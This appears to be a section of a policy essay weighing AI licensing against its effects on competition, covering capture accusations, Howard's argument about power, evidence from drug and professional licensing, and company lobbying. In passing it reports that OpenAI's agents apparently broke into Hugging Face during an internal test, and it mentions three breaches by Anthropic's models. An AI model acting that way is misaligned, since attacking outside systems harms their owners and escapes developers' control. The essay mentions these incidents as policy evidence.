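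Licensing could also hinder work on present harms even if it didn't divert attention from them. Guha and colleagues argue that outsiders can find and correct bias more easily in open models, which a government worried about catastrophe might restrict. AI Snake Oil made the same point about security in 2023, warning that exaggerated fears would lead companies to restrict access to their models further and make flaws harder for academics to study. A licensing law could reduce this conflict by giving independent researchers access to closed models, although they would still depend on the developer or the government for that access.

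## Effects on competition and the charge of bad faith

Any licensing requirement keeps some developers out of the market, at least until they qualify. Critics in 2023 predicted that AI licensing would let a few large companies control the best models. Some also accused those companies of wanting this outcome, though the prediction could be right even if the accusation is false.

### How fewer developers could mean more risk

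Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, lists five risks that would grow if only a handful of companies could build state-of-the-art models. When thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. When many employers screen applicants with one model, the same applicant may be rejected by all of them. A few companies would also set the limits of acceptable speech for everyone who writes with their models, and their chatbots' "opinions" could influence people's views on a large scale. Finally, the risk of regulatory capture would grow because licence holders would have even more power in policy debates and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

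Most of these risks come from having few suppliers, whether or not licensing is the cause. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that thousands of applications already relied on GPT-3.5 in 2023, when nobody needed a licence. They also expected a few companies to profit most from generative AI even without licensing, by adding it to their own products, selling access to models or selling chips. The argument against licensing therefore depends on how much it would increase existing concentration. The number of companies is also only a rough guide to the risk of uniform decisions, because ten models trained on much the same text may reject the same applicants.

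Companies can restrict access to their models without a licensing law. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, criticises OpenAI and Meta for moving towards proprietary models, and warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest hacking tools to selected users without needing such a law.

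### Evidence from drugs, devices and doctors

Guha and colleagues argue that licensing can raise the cost of entering a market, and that large companies can bear that cost more easily than small ones. They draw their evidence from industries that already require licences. They cite a study of 63 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, which found that the median cost of bringing a product to market was $1.141 billion. Another study found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers.

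The billion-dollar figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures investment in research and development, not the cost of getting approval. A company would have to discover a drug and test it on people even if the FDA did not exist, although it would probably run fewer and smaller trials. The study therefore shows that medicine is expensive to enter, but not how much of the expense comes from licensing. The device study has a similar problem, because patents and doctors' preference for familiar suppliers also protect established manufacturers.

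A fixed cost would also affect AI developers unequally. If preparing an application and paying for tests cost $5 million, that would add 5% to a training run costing $100 million, the top figure reported for GPT-4. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, so the same $5 million would have added almost 90%. Anderljung and his co-authors thought that anyone who could afford a run above their compute threshold could probably afford to comply. That is reasonable for runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but less so if the authority lowers the threshold to keep up with better methods.

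Waiting may hurt a newcomer more than fees do. An established company can keep selling its old model while officials examine the new one, but a start-up with a single product earns nothing until they finish. An agency could lower fees for small companies more easily than it could speed up their reviews without making them less thorough.

Some licensing schemes would burden the leading companies instead. The bill from Senators Warren and Graham would have required licences only from dominant platforms, so a new company could have grown for some time before needing one. Guha and colleagues criticise it for that reason, since a small company can launch an important model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT when it was still fairly obscure. Protecting newcomers in this way exempts some developers that regulators may need to watch, and no threshold entirely removes that conflict.

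The evidence on licensed professions suggests that licensing can reduce competition and still do some of what it is meant to do. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations, and that people without a licence earn less than licensed workers with similar education and experience. Other research suggests that stricter requirements bring smaller and smaller improvements in quality. Guha and colleagues describe how licensing in medicine, hairdressing and plumbing, combined with racist admissions to unions and professional schools, pushed Black Americans out of those trades. However, they also cite studies in which care improved after states began to license health workers such as midwives.

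### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the danger went well beyond high prices and weak competition. His essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), began as a critical review of "Frontier AI Regulation" by Anderljung and his co-authors. Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A government that insisted on a guarantee would have to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

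People inside the company would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow. If AI became extremely powerful, everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the model, train their own or take over the organisations that had it. Howard expected a society of "haves" and "have-nots", and thought the difference in power could end in violence. A licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful body in the world.

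If AI instead turns out to be merely useful, he argues, licensing would be unnecessary and might let companies capture a valuable market, which he calls a shame but something people can live with. His argument is therefore aimed at those who fear AI most, since the more powerful they expect it to become, the more they should worry about who controls it.

Howard's argument is weak where it assumes that licensing must guarantee a model can't cause harm. Anderljung and his co-authors wanted to reduce severe risks, and a licence could do that without eliminating them, just as driving licences can reduce accidents without preventing them all. Howard also contrasts licensing with a world of open frontier models, but most of the leading American companies were already keeping their weights secret. A fairer comparison is between closed models with and without official supervision. Supervision might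 even reduce the companies' power if officials could inspect the models and set conditions on their use.

The events of June 2026 made Howard's worry about officials more credible. For a few days, Commerce Secretary Lutnick decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. That is much closer to the power Howard feared than anything in a law on disclosure or audits.

Howard would rather have governments regulate dangerous uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many more experts can study them and build defences. He argues that developing a model is not harmful because a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this distinction between development and use harder to apply. OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test, which was both a use of the model and part of developing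 it. A law on commercial applications would not have covered that test.

### The accusations

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation about motive in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows an idea that economists use to explain coalitions for regulation. Devout Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought drinking was ruining society, while bootleggers gained from it because they could sell illegal alcohol without legal competition. In the AI debate, he wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open models. He also accused some of the apparent Baptists of being bootleggers, saying that universities, think tanks and campaign groups paid them to criticise AI.

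In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded Google Brain and once taught Altman, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source AI. He called proposals to license AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Elon Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

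On 29 October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduced. He judged the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio more gently, as sincere believers, or Baptists in Andreessen's terms. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he told Hinton that the two were "inadvertently" helping people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research.

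Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good defense of his own motives, but it doesn't refute Ng, whose complaint was about companies. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reports that Hassabis also denied the charge, telling CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, though one would expect him to deny it whether or not it was true.

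Licensing could also have hurt the accusers. Andreessen's firm invests in young AI companies, and Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. In *Open for Business*, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) examine who argues for and against "open" AI in the debate over regulation, and how those arguments serve the companies that use them. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect a model and build on it, but doubt that openness by itself produces real competition, because developers still depend on a few large companies for computing power.

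### What a motive can and cannot show

Andreessen concedes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. In his account of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, reformers sincerely wanted to end the danger from banks that were "too big to fail", but the large banks took over the reform and are now much larger. If he is right, sincere sponsors produced a law that favoured incumbents, so their motives didn't predict its effects. The banks' growth doesn't prove that the law favoured them, though, because some had already bought failing rivals during the financial crisis, before Congress passed it.

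The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a clearer case. Few people think it was meant to help Google, and large technology companies lobbied hard against parts of it. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became more concentrated and Google's share rose, apparently because websites dropped smaller suppliers first.

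Medical licensing shows that a rule can work even when its supporters have an interest in it. Guha and colleagues cite research linking political spending by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license other health care occupations. Doctors may gain from such laws, which limit who can compete with them. Yet some of the studies discussed in the same article found that licensing improved care. The lobbying research and the studies of care cover different periods and occupations, so they do not show that a particular self-interested campaign led to a good law.

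Kapoor and Narayanan turn from effects to motives in the last item on their list, regulatory capture. The other four risks follow from having few suppliers, whatever the motives of those who back licensing, and the arguments about falling training costs and shared security flaws don't rely on the charge of capture either. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the "ongoing lobbying for a licensing regime can be seen as regulatory capture", which is a claim about what companies were doing in 2023. The charge is mild, and they do not accuse anyone of lying about the risks. But lobbying for a law is at most an attempt at capture, and whether it succeeded would depend on how the agency behaved afterwards.

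A sponsor's self-interest matters when other people have to take the sponsor's word for something. In 2023 senators could not test unreleased models and knew little about what complying with a licence would cost a small company. On those subjects they had good reason to discount what Altman and Microsoft told them and to ask someone with less at stake. They had less reason to discount claims that others could check, such as the claim that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

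A company deserves more trust when it admits something that could hurt it. OpenAI had little to gain from announcing that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the announcement is easier to believe. Interests also distort what opponents of regulation say, since a company that expects to pay for compliance may exaggerate the cost.

### Unenforceable and stifling at once

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noticed that people who call licensing unenforceable often also say that it would stifle competition. He thought the two claims could hardly both be true, because a law either stops other developers or doesn't. He allowed one exception, a law that harms other developers' efforts but not enough to achieve its purpose. Howard's essay is open to the same objection, since he calls the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective" but also expects it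 to concentrate power to a disastrous degree.

The usual answer is that a licensing law burdens only those who obey it. Suppose 20 organisations could build a certain model, and 15 of them would obey the law. If the cost and delay drive away 10 of the 15, law-abiding customers have only 5 suppliers left. The 5 developers who ignore the law carry on, and their share of the developers building the model rises from a quarter to half. One reader answered Mowshowitz with a similar example. American restrictions on opioids reduced legal use and probably total use, but many people turned to illegal dealers.

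Customers' behaviour makes the answer more plausible. A hospital or a bank would be unlikely to build its systems on an illegal model, even if its staff could easily download one. It would choose among the licensed suppliers, and so would be exposed to the shared flaws and uniform decisions that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Criminals would use the illegal model anyway, which is consistent with Howard's list of "haves". That list includes organised crime and people who download stolen weights, as well as governments and big companies.

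Kapoor and Narayanan predict that only a handful of companies would be able to build the newest models, but that too many people to police would eventually be able to build a model of any given ability. Timing removes some of the remaining conflict between these predictions, because a few companies can still be the only ones able to build the newest models while more people become able to match older ones.

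But this answer limits the critics' case. If licensing can drive law-abiding developers away, it is enforceable against them, so the case against it depends on the danger coming from somebody else. That assumption is fair for terrorists and criminals but poor for accidents at large companies that obey the law, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or the three breaches by Anthropic's models. A licence would at least apply to the developers responsible for those accidents, and any loss of competition might bring some gain in safety. The answer also fails if almost everyone would comply, because the law would then be enforceable, even though it reduced competition.

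The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a small test of how restrictions affect competition. It burdened Anthropic, which complied, but left the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 available. Because the suspension was sudden and covered only one company's products, it is weak evidence of who would enter or leave the market under a licence with published rules.

### What companies lobbied for

The companies' record on binding rules is mixed, though one might expect them to welcome such rules if they had wanted regulation as a barrier against competitors. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022, arguing that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate to introduce licensing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with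 the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

Newcomers also lobbied. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, opposed strict rules for foundation models in the AI Act, and that November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. This supports the view that young companies saw heavy regulation as a threat. It also shows that a start-up with allies in government can have considerable influence, which is missing from the argument that incumbents capture regulators.

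California's SB 1047 divided the leading companies in 2024. The bill did not require a licence, but developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill, Musk supported it, and Newsom vetoed it.

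OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the simplest version of the bootlegger story, in which a leading company favours almost any burden that falls harder on smaller rivals. It is not strong evidence, because the bill exempted most smaller rivals and so offered OpenAI little protection from them. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, which is consistent with its 2023 testimony but would also suit a company that expected Congress to do nothing. By May 2025, Altman was asking senators for regulation that would not slow OpenAI down. The record better fits a company that wants light rules and some say in writing them than one with a consistent plan to keep competitors out of the market.

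Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on how companies influence American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews record the opinions of a small group and don't measure influence, but they suggest that Andreessen and LeCun described only one form of capture, and perhaps not the most common one.

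In 2026 some leading companies asked for firmer rules again. In July Hassabis called for a self-regulatory body of AI experts, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Most brokerage firms have to join it, and brokers must pass its exams before dealing with the public. An AI body with the same powers would come close to a licensing system that the industry helps to run. Industry involvement would give the body expertise that government agencies lack, but LeCun's warning would apply to it more directly than to them.

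Anthropic went further in October by circulating a bill that would let a judge suspend dangerous models, including its own. The bill would put the company's business at real risk, which is some evidence of sincerity. But Anthropic had just lost two products to a government letter with no published standard, so it also had good reason to prefer a judge and a narrow definition of danger. A company could propose much the same bill out of self-interest or concern for safety, so the bill isn't evidence of which mattered more to Anthropic.

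### Competition without a licensing law

Several companies have had the top-ranked model since 2023. GPT-4 led Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Google took first place that August, and xAI took it with Grok 3 in February 2025. Musk had announced xAI only in July 2023, two months after Altman's testimony. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, which is based on tests rather than votes. OpenAI did not keep the lead it had when it proposed licensing on either measure.

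Newcomers could therefore reach the front when nobody needed a licence. Having billions of dollars helped, and all the leaders were rich companies or had rich backers. This record shows what a licensing law might have put at risk, but not whether the law would have caused that harm. A two-week review might not have stopped xAI, but a ten-month review could have kept Grok 3 off the market until several better models were out.

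China's filing requirement is the only large system of prior approval, and it has left the country with more than the handful of developers the critics would have predicted. The first group approved included young companies such as Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the regulator has accepted hundreds of services since. An early start probably did help Baidu, since later applicants have often waited longer.

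That is only modest reassurance about an American licence, because a Chinese company can train a model and publish its weights while it waits for approval. Tests for forbidden content are also much cheaper than tests for dangerous abilities. And the Chinese government wants its AI companies to succeed, and may process their applications accordingly.

The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, so the main prediction about competition remains largely untested. The state laws on disclosure and audits cannot test it, because they do not make developers wait for approval and they place their heaviest duties on large companies. A useful test would measure how long new and established developers each waited for a licensing decision, how many newcomers gave up, and whether customers had fewer models to choose from a few years later. If the licensing authority published these figures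 from the start, it would be much harder for incumbents to benefit unnoticed.
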